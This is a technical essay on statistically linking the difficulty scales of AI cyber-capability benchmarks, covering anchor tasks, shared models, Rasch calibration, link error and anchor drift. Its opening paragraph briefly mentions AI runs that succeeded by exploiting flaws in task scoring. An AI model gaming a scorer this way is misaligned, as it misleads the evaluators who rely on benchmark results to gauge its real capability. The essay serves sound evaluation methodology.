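Re-running AI systems takes less work than testing people, but it still takes a lot. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks down and staff have to check for successes that exploited a flaw in the scoring. Running ten common systems on a new set of this size would take about 10,000 runs. Long tasks add to the work, and METR's revision raised the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

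### Checking that the sets are connected

Before fitting anything, an evaluator can draw the design as a network, with a line from each system to every task it attempted. Two sets can share a scale only if a path of these lines connects them. The table shows a small example with five systems and three sets, in which all tasks within a set are equally hard.

| System | Set X | Set Y | Set Z |
|---|---|---|---|
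| A | 73% | not run | not run |
| B | 50% | 73% | not run |
| C | not run | 50% | not run |
| D | not run | not run | 50% |
| E | not run | not run | 73% |

With one point for each set, the network has two separate pieces, A–X–B–Y–C and D–Z–E. A success rate of 73% means that a system's ability is one logit above the set's difficulty. If set X has a difficulty of 0, A has an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0. B's 73% on Y puts that set at −1, and C's 50% on Y puts C at −1 as well. A is therefore two logits ahead of C, although they have no tasks in common.

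Any difficulty $z$ for set Z fits the data equally well, provided D has an ability of $z$ and E has an ability of $z+1$. With $z=0$, E is as strong as A, the best system in the other piece. With $z=-2$, E is only as strong as C, the worst system in that piece. Software that assumes abilities cluster around one average will still report a difficulty for Z, but that estimate comes from the assumption, not from the results.

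Running E on set X would connect the pieces. If E solved 50% of X, its ability would be 0, which would put both Z and D at −1. The connection would then depend on E having the same balance of skills as the other systems. In CAISI's comparison of puzzles with exploit development, links through GPT-5.5 and through Mythos Preview differed by 0.89 logits, so one connecting system is a weak basis for a scale.

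The connecting results also need to include both successes and failures. If E solved every task in X, the fitted values for E, D and Z would rise without limit.

Tasks a system never attempted should stay blank. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) treats unattempted questions as missing values and excludes questions with fewer than 30 test takers. Counting the blanks in the table as failures would connect all three sets with invented results.

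### Rules for choosing anchor tasks

Most advice on how many anchors to use comes from exams. Weber and colleagues cite Coffman's 1971 recommendation to share 20 questions or 20% of the test, whichever is more. They also describe a 1988 comparison by Hills and colleagues that kept the number of unshared questions at 45 and found that 10 to 30 anchors worked well but five did not. More anchors help because their errors average out. If the estimate from each anchor of the gap between two sets is off by about half a logit in a random direction, the average of five anchors is off by about 0.22 logits and the average of 20 by about 0.11.

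These rules may be too lenient for cyber tasks, because exams have far more test takers. In Weber and colleagues' simulations, samples of fewer than 100 people gave inadequate estimates. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, which compares 69 linking techniques on data from 1,000 real exams, uses samples of 50 to 2,000. A system can't realistically guess the flag in a capture-the-flag puzzle, which is an advantage because Weber and colleagues found that links were much better when test takers were unlikely to guess the answer. Links were also better when the anchors sharply separated strong test takers from weak ones.

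The derivations in *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* favour anchors of medium difficulty, because scores on them correlate best with scores on the whole test. Examiners have traditionally used a miniature version of the full test instead, with the same range from easy to hard. When one group of systems is much stronger than the other, medium difficulty should lie between the abilities of the two groups. If older systems have an ability of −1 and newer ones an ability of +1, they solve 27% and 73% of anchors with a difficulty of 0. They solve only 2% and 12% of anchors with a difficulty of 3, so a few runs might all fail. Some easier and harder anchors are still necessary if the two scales may have different units, because the units can't be compared using anchors of equal difficulty.

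Anchors should also have the same mix of skills as the full set, although the evidence for this rule is less clear. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker (2015), in *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints*, tested it on four professional exams of 35 to 100 questions. They randomly divided each exam's candidates into two groups, treated the groups as if they had taken different versions, and linked them through various blocks of questions. Since both groups had taken the same exam, a perfect link would have left the scores unchanged. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker concluded that anchors may not need to strictly match the exam's content if the exam measures one ability, and that using all the shared questions may be better than using a smaller, more representative block.

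Random halves of one group of candidates have nearly the same balance of skills, so this is an easy test for unbalanced anchors. Groups of AI systems can differ much more. Suppose newer systems are one logit better than older ones at cryptography and two logits better at web security, and the full sets contain equal amounts of both. The average improvement is 1.5 logits, but anchors drawn only from cryptography would show an improvement of 1. The evaluator would underestimate both the ability of the newer systems and the difficulty of the newer set by half a logit. For cyber tasks, it seems safer to keep the rule.

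An anchor has to be the same task in both sets, with the same software versions, tools, hints, time limit, budget, scoring and treatment of safety refusals. An updated suite can retain a large overlap with the original. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and altered 53, but 13 of the alterations only revised the estimate of how long a person would need. If all 53 were among the original tasks, about 115 tasks stayed the same for an AI system.

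Finally, anchors should be secret, because developers may train on published tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the public share of its task suite at about 15%. Secrecy makes it harder for organisations to share anchors, and METR will run its private tasks on open-weight models only through providers that retain no data. Weber and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to link successive tests in a chain through different anchors, so that a leak affects only part of the chain. Each extra link adds error. Evaluators also need to test whether old anchors have leaked or become too easy.

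### What a set of 40 tasks can manage

A set the size of Cybench can meet only some of these rules. Twenty anchors would be half the set, leaving only 20 new tasks, and Weber and colleagues warn that short tests can end up with more shared questions than unique ones. Eight anchors would be 20% of the set, but Hills and colleagues found in their comparison that five were too few and ten were enough, so eight may not be enough. Eight anchors would also put only one or two in each of Cybench's six categories, so one unusual task could misrepresent a whole skill.

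The difficulty rule may be harder still to meet. In the 2024 runs of Cybench, only seven of the 40 tasks had both successes and failures, so an evaluator could have used at most seven anchors to place the eight systems tested relative to a stronger group. A set of any size can use identical environments and scoring. A new private set can also meet the secrecy rule, at least until its owners give the anchors to another laboratory. Cybench cannot meet it because its tasks are public.

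For sets this small, shared AI systems are usually better than shared tasks because all 40 tasks can help link the sets, except those that all the systems solve or all fail. Neither set has to make room for old tasks.

### How many common systems are enough

The METR revision also made it possible to test common-system linking. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, used seven systems to link the two versions of METR's time horizon. The table gives the 50% horizons that METR published for seven systems in January.

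| System | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons,

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 H_{\text{old}},$$

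where $\alpha$ is the shift and $\beta$ the slope. If $\beta=1$, the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor, and a system with twice another's horizon on the old version still has twice its horizon on the new one. Costa estimated a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. With a slope of 1.206, a ratio of 2 between two systems becomes 2.3 and a ratio of 10 becomes 16.

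A shift only moves the trend line up or down, but a slope other than 1 changes the rate of growth. On the old version, METR found that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Dividing by the slope of 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR found on the new version. Across Costa's confidence interval, the converted doubling time ranges from 119 to 162 days, and the upper end is almost the same as the original 165.

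This slope depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. Costa's method gives a slope of 1.26 on the rounded values in the table. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, which may explain the difference from 1.206. Without the two GPT-4 models, the slope for the other five systems is 1.03, with a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.5, so those five alone give no evidence that the scales differ by more than a shift. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, but this check can't detect the dependence on the pair because at least one GPT-4 model always remains.

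With seven common systems, only a large departure from a slope of 1 is detectable. Costa calculated that a link like this has an 80% chance of detecting a departure of about 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a departure of 10%, which would change a doubling time of 165 days to 150, would take about 31 common systems. He found a similar limit of about 25% when he used six systems to link MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Detecting a 10% departure there would take about 23 systems. By comparison, eleven systems took both halves of CWE-bench, and CAISI's table of exploit-development and puzzle scores has four.

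The slope can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. For the MMLU link, Costa estimated a slope of 0.976 in logits, 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the percentages. Logits suit scores bounded by 0% and 100%, though Costa cautions that this doesn't make them the only correct choice. The logit slope is close to 1, but the sample is small and the confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the estimate doesn't establish a pure shift.

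Costa uses ordinary least squares, which treats the old scores as exact, so errors in them make the estimated slope too shallow. METR's margins of error often reach a factor of 2 in either direction. If errors of that size were independent between the two versions, the true slope would be about 1.28 rather than the estimated 1.206. The bias is probably smaller, because the versions share many tasks and therefore some of their errors. Costa would prefer a method that allows for error in both scores.

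Least squares also gives every system equal weight, even though Claude Opus 4.5's old horizon could plausibly have been anything from 110 to 1,268 minutes. It fails the symmetry requirement for equating because it is a method of prediction, but the failure is minor here. Predicting the old horizons in the table from the new ones and inverting the result gives a slope of 1.28 instead of 1.26.

An evaluator needs fewer systems if their scores are widely spread. The error in the slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the scores and to the square root of the number of systems, so doubling the spread helps as much as using four times as many systems. The systems should also fill the range between the extremes. METR's table has no systems between 9 and 56 minutes on the old version, so an evaluator can't tell from it whether the relationship is a straight line. All seven systems in the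 table also come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and systems from other developers might give a different link.

Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models. Anyone can download and keep these models' weights, so evaluators could run the same models on each new task set for years, provided they also preserve the agent software. None of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample had a METR horizon, so evaluators would have to build such a panel almost from scratch. The strongest systems are mostly proprietary, and evaluators would still have to run those on both the old and new tasks while they remain available.

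## Calculating the link and its uncertainty

When two task sets have separate difficulty scales, linking them means finding the slope $A$ and shift $B$ in

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B.$$

The same formula converts difficulties. An evaluator can calculate $A$ and $B$ from the anchors' published difficulties or, if the raw results are available, fit a single model to both sets.

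### Matching averages and spreads

Suppose an old and a new task set share four anchor tasks. One laboratory estimated the old set's difficulties from the results of a group of older systems, another estimated the new set's from a stronger group, and each defined its own group's average ability as zero. The anchors therefore look easier on the new scale.

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new |
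|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

In the Rasch model the slope is 1, and the shift $B$ is the difference between the two averages, 1.0. This value also minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the old difficulties and the shifted new ones. A system with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale is at 2.5 on the old one. Its predicted success rate on the hardest anchor is 65% with the new numbers and 62% with the old, so the conversion hardly changes the prediction.

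This is the Rasch form of *mean/mean* linking. Weeks (2010), a guide to the test-linking package *plink*, gives the two-parameter version, in which the slope is the anchors' average discrimination on the new scale divided by their average on the old one. If those averages were 1.2 and 1.0, the slope would be 1.2, the shift would be 1.1, and the system at 1.5 would move to 2.9.

*Mean/sigma* linking takes the slope from the difficulties instead:

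$$A = \frac{\sigma(b_{\text{old}})}{\sigma(b_{\text{new}})}, \qquad B = \mu(b_{\text{old}}) - A\,\mu(b_{\text{new}}).$$

The mean-sigma method gives the converted anchors the same average and standard deviation as the old ones, which requires no minimisation. In the example, the standard deviations are 1.118 for the old difficulties and 1.122 for the new, so $A$ is 0.996, $B$ is 0.998, and the system at 1.5 moves to 2.49. With only a few anchors, the ratio of the standard deviations is unstable. Estimation error also widens the spread of the difficulties, so if the new ones are much noisier than the old, the estimated slope is too low. Random errors of half a logit in only the new difficulties would reduce the estimate to about 0.93 when the true slope is 1.

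An evaluator can also give more weight to the better-measured anchors. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* (Fischer, Rohm and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that weights each difficulty by the inverse of its squared standard error, separately on each scale. Separate weights are risky when one group of systems is much stronger. If the older systems have abilities near 0 and the newer ones near 2 on the old scale, the older systems give the most precise difficulty estimates for the easier anchors, and the newer systems for the harder ones. The two averages then give the most weight to different anchors, and in the four-anchor example a true shift of 1.0 would come out as about 0.2. Giving each anchor a single weight, based on the combined error of its two difficulties, avoids this.

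The same formulas work for shared systems, with abilities in place of difficulties. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes this design for exams. Some examinees take both tests, and the mean and sigma method aligns their two sets of ability estimates.

### Matching predicted success rates

A one-logit difference in difficulty changes the predicted success rate a lot for a task that systems solve half the time, but very little for one they almost never solve. Methods that average the difficulties ignore this. Characteristic-curve methods instead find the $A$ and $B$ that bring the success rates predicted from the two sets of difficulties closest together.

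Haebara's method minimises the squared differences anchor by anchor,

$$\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\sum_i \left[P_i^{\text{old}}(\theta)-P_i^{\text{new}}(\theta)\right]^2,$$

where $P_i^{\text{new}}$ is the prediction after conversion and the weights $w(\theta)$ concentrate on the abilities that matter. Stocking and Lord's method first adds up the predictions for all the anchors and then compares the totals:

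$$\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\left[\sum_i P_i^{\text{old}}(\theta)-\sum_i P_i^{\text{new}}(\theta)\right]^2.$$

For a system with an ability of 0.5 on the old scale, the old difficulties predict success rates of 82%, 62%, 38% and 18% on the four anchors, and the new difficulties, shifted by 1.0, predict 83%, 60%, 35% and 20%. Haebara's criterion counts all four discrepancies. Stocking and Lord's compares only the expected number of anchors solved, 2.00 and 1.98, so the discrepancies almost cancel. This makes Haebara's criterion more informative when there are few anchors. If its minimum value is large, the anchors imply different links.

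Both curve methods cope well with anchors at the extremes. Suppose a fifth anchor has an old difficulty of 5 and a new difficulty of 6, where agreement with the others would require 4. Averaging the five differences reduces the shift from 1.0 to 0.6. The curve methods leave it at almost exactly 1.0, because systems with abilities between −1 and 2 have a predicted success rate below 5% on this anchor whichever difficulty is right. This is an advantage for cyber benchmarks, where many tasks have very uncertain difficulties because they have only one or two recorded successes.

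Weeks points out that the usual versions treat the old parameters as error-free. Haebara also proposed a symmetric criterion, which adds the discrepancies from converting in both directions. This criterion is better when both sets of difficulties come from small groups of systems.

### Fitting both sets at once

*Concurrent calibration* skips the separate scales. One model receives all the results, with a single difficulty for each anchor and a single ability for each shared system, and the software finds the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. In other words, it minimises

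$$-\sum_{\text{attempts}} \left[x\ln P + (1-x)\ln(1-P)\right],$$

where $x$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two different groups took the sets, the model should let them have different average abilities. In the formulation of Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning*, the first group's mean and standard deviation are fixed at 0 and 1 and the second group's are estimated.

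*Fixed-parameter calibration* minimises the same quantity in two stages. The evaluator first fits the old set, then holds the anchors at their old difficulties while estimating the new abilities and the difficulties of the remaining tasks. In the example, the anchors stay at −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the new fit puts a system at 2.5, and systems of that ability solve a new task half the time, the task's difficulty is 2.5 on the old scale. Published results don't change when someone tests another model, which suits an institute that maintains a scale over several years. However, any error in the old difficulties carries over into every later result, usually without appearing in the error bars.

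Fischer and colleagues compared both methods with mean/mean and weighted mean/mean linking on simulated results from four school tests of 25 questions each. Neighbouring tests had 3, 5, 7 or 9 anchors between them, and each sample had 500 or 3,000 pupils. The concurrent fit converged in only 813 of 1,600 samples (50.8%), while the other three methods always converged and gave almost the same results. The failures depended strongly on the number of anchors. The software may also be partly responsible, because the concurrent fits used a different estimation algorithm to save computing time.

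With ample data, the choice of linking method may make little difference. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* puts ten health questionnaires on one scale. In that study, Stocking–Lord linking of a sample of 691 Dutch arthritis patients almost exactly reproduced the scale from a concurrent fit.

For a few dozen tasks and about a dozen systems that have all taken both sets, concurrent Rasch calibration seems the best starting point because it uses every result. If only difficulty estimates are available, a simple shift is adequate for well-measured anchors, and Haebara's method is safer when some anchors are extreme. Fixed-parameter calibration suits adding a few new systems or tasks to an established scale. Both fixed-parameter and concurrent calibration assume that no anchor has changed in difficulty, and in simulations by Engels and colleagues, both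 methods recovered trends worst when the changes were mostly in one direction.

### How precisely systems measure a task

If all the systems have about the same, known ability, the standard error of a task's difficulty is approximately

$$SE(b) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

after $n$ independent attempts with a success rate of $P$. Twelve systems with five runs each make 60 attempts. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.26 logits. It rises to 0.43 at 10%, and to about 1.0 if only one of the 60 attempts succeeds.

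But the 60 attempts are not independent. One system may know the relevant software unusually well, another may keep misusing the same tool, and five runs will repeat the peculiarity five times. Suppose that systems deviate from their overall ability on a given task with a standard deviation of one logit. For $S$ systems with $R$ runs each, the standard error at 50% success becomes roughly

$$SE(b) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{4}{SR}}.$$

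The second term is the luck of individual attempts, which more runs reduce. The first depends only on the number of systems.

| Systems | Runs each | Total attempts | Approximate standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.29 |

Doubling the number of systems therefore reduces the uncertainty more than doing ten times as many runs. The one logit assumed here is only an illustration. An evaluator can estimate the true figure by measuring how much more systems' success rates on a task vary than their abilities and the number of runs would explain.

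Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated 25 to 1,000 models answering 100 questions and found that errors in the estimated question difficulties fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of models. They fitted this rule only to simulations with 100 or more models. If it also held for fewer, 12 models would give errors almost three times as large as 100 would. Real errors should be larger still, because the simulation doesn't include models that are unusually good or bad at particular questions for their overall ability.

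*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concluded more optimistically, from a series of checks, that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates. It ran each model up to 32 times on each question. But those runs provide little evidence of how a thirteenth model would do, and a link between cyber benchmarks usually has to hold for systems nobody has tested yet.

### Why related models count for less

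Models from one developer often share training data, training methods and safety rules, so a task that is unusually hard for one is likely to be unusually hard for the others. Systems can also be related through their agent software, since Stanford AIMS Lab notes that estimated ability on agent benchmarks partly reflects that software.

The usual formula for clustered samples shows how much the relationship costs. If $S$ systems come in families of $m$, and the peculiarities of two members of a family have a correlation of $r$, the effective number of systems is

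$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

Twelve systems in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, provide as much information as 4.8 independent systems. With five runs per system, the standard error of a task's difficulty rises from 0.39 to about 0.52 logits.

Language-model benchmarks show evidence of such family patterns. Takayama and Shimizu found that, on MMLU's questions about government and politics, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands when plotted against estimated ability, and that models derived from Mistral dominated one band. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) tested whether selecting questions according to the model families they favour can change a ranking. On four of five benchmarks, this selection reversed the order of nearly tied models more often than chance would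 explain. Neither result concerns cyber tasks, but GPT-5.5's unusually strong puzzle results in CAISI's comparison show that an individual system's profile of strengths and weaknesses can matter in cyber benchmarks too.

Evaluators should therefore choose shared systems from several developers and treat each family as one unit when estimating uncertainty. Costa's seven shared systems would then count as only two units.

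### The error of the link

In the four-anchor example, suppose that each difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.26 on both scales and that the errors are independent. The difference between an anchor's two difficulties then has a standard error of 0.37, and the average of the four differences has a standard error of 0.18. The estimated shift is 1.0, with a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 1.36.

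The differences in the table vary by only 0.1 around their average. With errors of 0.37, such close agreement would occur by chance about one time in 25. An evaluator who calculated the error in the average from this spread alone would report 0.06, which is too small given how imprecisely the difficulties were measured.

Estimating the slope adds more uncertainty. With the same errors, the mean/sigma slope of 1.00 has a standard error of about 0.16 and a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 1.37. The resulting error in a converted ability grows with its distance from the anchors' average. The system at 1.5 is two logits above that average on the new scale, so the slope contributes about 0.33 to its error, and the total link error is 0.37. Fixing the slope at 1 would halve the reported error but hide any real difference in units. With four anchors, it is reasonable to report the simple shift along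 with results for a few other plausible slopes.

The system's ability is uncertain too. If it solved about half of 40 equally hard tasks, the estimate of its ability has a standard error of 0.32 before linking. Combining this with the link error raises it to 0.37 if the slope is fixed and 0.49 if the slope is estimated.

CAISI's puzzle and exploit-development results allow a similar calculation with real systems. The shifts calculated separately for the four systems average 0.73 logits, with a standard error of 0.21 based on their spread. With only four values, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4 logits, so the puzzles could be slightly easier than ExploitBench or much easier. This interval treats the two Anthropic models as independent, so it may be too narrow.

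Some errors don't show up in any such interval. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public sources of MMLU results that had 22 models in common. One source recorded whether the model's answer was correct, and the other recorded the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Ability estimates for the same models tended to be higher with the first source, even with the question difficulties held fixed. Much of the gap disappeared when they converted the probabilities into right or wrong answers. Including more models would have made the estimate of this mismatch more precise, but would not have removed the mismatch.

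### Resampling systems and tasks

When formulas become unwieldy, the bootstrap provides an alternative. The evaluator repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and checks how much the link changes:

1. Draw systems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original group, keeping all the runs of a system together. If systems are related, draw whole families instead.
2. Draw anchors in the same way, and draw the other tasks separately within each set. Keep closely related tasks together, such as several flags on one vulnerability.
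3. Refit the model and recalculate the link.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the links as the interval.

Resampling systems shows how the link might change with a different group of systems, and resampling tasks shows how it might change with different anchors. A comparison of two named systems requires resampling only the tasks, but a claim that one benchmark is a logit harder than another for AI systems in general requires resampling both.

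An evaluator who resamples the data to estimate uncertainty has to refit the whole model each time. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), which examines 889 sets of test data, does this by resampling the test takers. It describes the standard error as a lower bound when the calculation treats the question parameters as known. Small samples can make the refits fail, and in 11 cases at most three succeeded. An evaluator should report how many refits failed, since the successful ones may come from samples that are unusually easy to fit.

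The bootstrap cannot make up for a shortage of data. Resampling four anchors can produce only 35 different combinations, and one resample in 64, on average, contains the same anchor four times, which leaves the mean/sigma slope undefined. Small samples also make the bootstrap interval too narrow. For CAISI's four systems, resampling the shifts gives a standard error of 0.18 instead of 0.21.

### Errors along a chain

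An evaluator who has no direct overlap between the oldest and newest sets can link each set to the next and add up the shifts. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

$$SE_{\text{chain}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2+\cdots+SE_k^2}.$$

Four links, each with a standard error of 0.3 logits, have a combined standard error of $\sqrt{4\times0.09}=0.6$ logits. The 95% interval extends about 1.2 logits in either direction, so a system with a predicted success rate of 50% could have a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. An error of this size can also change an estimate of how fast AI capability is growing.

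The square-root rule underestimates the total error if the links share a bias. For example, if every new set has anchors that developers have trained on, every shift might be wrong by 0.3 in the same direction, and the total error over four links would be 1.2. Errors in slopes multiply, so four slopes that are each 5% too high stretch the final scale by 22%.

The best remedy is to link the oldest and newest sets directly, by having some preserved systems take both. If the direct estimate of the shift has a standard error of 0.3, a weighted average of it and the chain's estimate has a standard error of about 0.27. The two estimates should also agree to within about 1.3 logits in 95% of cases, so a larger gap suggests that at least one link is biased.

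### What small groups of models do to the software

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well common estimation tools handle AI data. Benchmarks have far more questions and fewer test takers than most exams, and the abilities of AI models may be skewed or fall into clusters. Jiang and colleagues took question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and used them to simulate results under three item response models. Because they had chosen the true values, they could check the estimates against them. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four tools:

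- marginal maximum likelihood, which estimates the questions' parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many plausible sets of parameter values;
- variational inference, a faster approximation to the same kind of calculation;
- a pseudo-Siamese estimator, which uses neural networks.

Researchers have found that classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators can run on these benchmarks, but they can give unreliable rankings and question parameters when the group of models is small or not normally distributed.

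*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that py-irt, a scalable tool that uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives, and left it out of its analysis of real benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* introduced a pseudo-Siamese estimator. According to *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), the evaluation of that estimator covered the accuracy of its estimates and rankings but not the uncertainty around them, which a link needs.

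Cyber evaluators can avoid these weaknesses because a table with 40 tasks and 12 systems is small enough for marginal maximum likelihood or MCMC. They still have to deal with the small number of systems and the uneven spread of their abilities, which no choice of software fully solves. If a model assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it pulls the estimates for unusually strong or weak systems towards the mean. A new system measured at 3.0, with a standard error of 0.5, would end up at 2.4. When a group consists of several old, weak systems and a few new, strong ones, this pull can make progress look smaller than it was. Estimating each system's ability without such an assumption avoids the pull, but then a system that solves every task has no finite ability estimate.

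Having few systems also limits how complex the statistical model can be. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to fit a two-parameter model to results from 15 language models, but the fit didn't converge, even with the discriminations restrained. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2. The one-parameter (Rasch) model did converge and ranked the language models in the same order. The Rasch model is therefore the sensible default for a dozen cyber systems, although it is less realistic.

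### Bayesian calibration of changing task sets

Bayesian methods can carry link error into later results. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, apply one to the Duolingo English Test, whose questions change continuously. They fit each quarter's results separately, and each fit produces many plausible sets of question parameters instead of one best estimate. They then solve a robust version of Haebara's problem separately for 200 of these sets per quarter and convert each set with its own slope and shift. The spread of the converted values therefore includes the uncertainty of the link.

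Over four quarters, the combined estimates of question location correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data. The reported uncertainty was slightly too small, by about 9% for the questions with the fewest responses. But each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test takers, so the study isn't evidence that the method works with a dozen.

Solving the link separately for each plausible set of values would still work for small cyber benchmarks. Jewsbury and colleagues' method for combining quarters would need more care, because it assumes that different people took the test each quarter. Benchmarks linked through shared systems violate this assumption, and counting those systems as new test takers each time would make the results look too certain. A single Bayesian fit to all the results, with one ability for each shared system, avoids the double counting and is easy to run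 on benchmarks this small.

Every Bayesian fit also needs a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible. With hundreds of thousands of responses the prior hardly matters, but with few it can determine the result. Suppose that systems with an ability of 0 fail a task in all 60 attempts. If the prior for the task's difficulty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is 3.0, but with a standard deviation of 3 it is 4.7. Jewsbury and colleagues base their priors on features of the questions, and cyber evaluators could use expert estimates or human completion times. A task with no successes would still be a poor anchor, because its place on the scale would come mostly from the prior.

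## Checking whether the anchor tasks have changed

All the methods for calculating a link assume that an anchor is equally hard on both occasions. Psychometricians call a change in a question's difficulty *parameter drift*. Exam questions drift when schools change what they teach or when candidates tell others what was on the test. Cyber tasks can drift for similar reasons, and also because evaluators keep changing the software that the tasks and the AI systems run on.

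### Changed tasks and changed conditions

After a hacking competition, players often publish explanations of how they solved each puzzle. If these end up in a model's training data, the model may remember a solution that earlier models had to work out, which makes the puzzle easier for the newer model even though the puzzle itself hasn't changed.

Software updates can change a task for every system. An update might break a program the solution depends on and make the task impossible, or it might open a shortcut the task's author never intended.

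Repairs to faulty questions or scoring can also have large effects. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, about 5% of which were invalid. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third-lowest before other researchers revised the benchmark and second-highest afterwards. If only the scoring has changed, evaluators can apply the new rules to any old attempts they have kept.

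A larger budget or different agent software changes the test conditions even if the task stays the same. The 2024 Cybench runs allowed 15 steps per task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a 39-task version of Cybench, allowed three submissions per attempt and capped spending at $2.10 per attempt for most models. DeepSeek v4 Flash, one of the models tested, averaged 145 tool calls per attempt.

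Refusals are another test condition. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of Cybench in Kassianik and colleagues' first run and 87.2% in their second, after OpenAI had verified their account. All 106 failures in the first run were refusals, so the first score doesn't measure Sol's skill. Kassianik and colleagues note that other things may also have changed between the runs. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did worse the second time (72.6% instead of 79.5%). An evaluator who linked two task sets through Sol, using an unverified account on one and a verified account on the other, could misestimate the shift by about four logits.

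Dropping an anchor is enough if only that task has changed. A change in testing conditions also affects the remaining anchors, so the evaluator has to run the systems again under matching conditions. Rerunning a preserved older system helps to tell which kind of change occurred.

| What changed | Preserved older system, run again under its old conditions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models learned a published solution | Same success rate as before | Drop the anchor |
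| The task's software or environment | Different success rate on that task | Treat it as a new task |
| The scoring | Different scores, even for identical attempts | Rescore the old attempts |
| Agent software, budget or refusals | Same success rate, until it runs under the new conditions | Rerun the systems under matching conditions |

The first row assumes that the older system has no web access. If it has access, it may look up the published solution too.

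### One leaked anchor

The four anchors in the earlier example had differences between old and new difficulty of 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 logits, which gave a shift of 1.0. Suppose the two sets also share a fifth anchor, and the newer systems saw its solution in training. They solve it so often that it looks very easy on the new scale, and its difference is 3.0. The mean shift is now

$$\frac{1.1+0.9+0.9+1.1+3.0}{5} = 1.4,$$

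while the median is 1.1.

The error makes the newer systems look stronger than they are. Zero on each scale is the average ability of that scale's group, so the shift between the scales equals the newer group's average lead over the older one. The leak raises this lead from 1.0 to 1.4 logits, which overstates progress by 40%. A system with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale is placed at 2.9 on the old scale instead of 2.5, and its predicted success rate on an old task of difficulty 2.5 rises from 50% to 60%. The new tasks also look 0.4 logits harder than they are. A broken anchor has the opposite effect, because the newer systems' failures on it look like a lack of ability.

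### Displacement and its cut-offs

The usual check compares an anchor's fixed difficulty with the difficulty that the new results imply. The gap between them is the anchor's *displacement*. Winsteps' *Displacement measures*, a page from the manual of a program for Rasch analysis, gives a way to calculate it by hand:

$$\text{displacement} = \frac{O-E_0}{E_1-E_0}.$$

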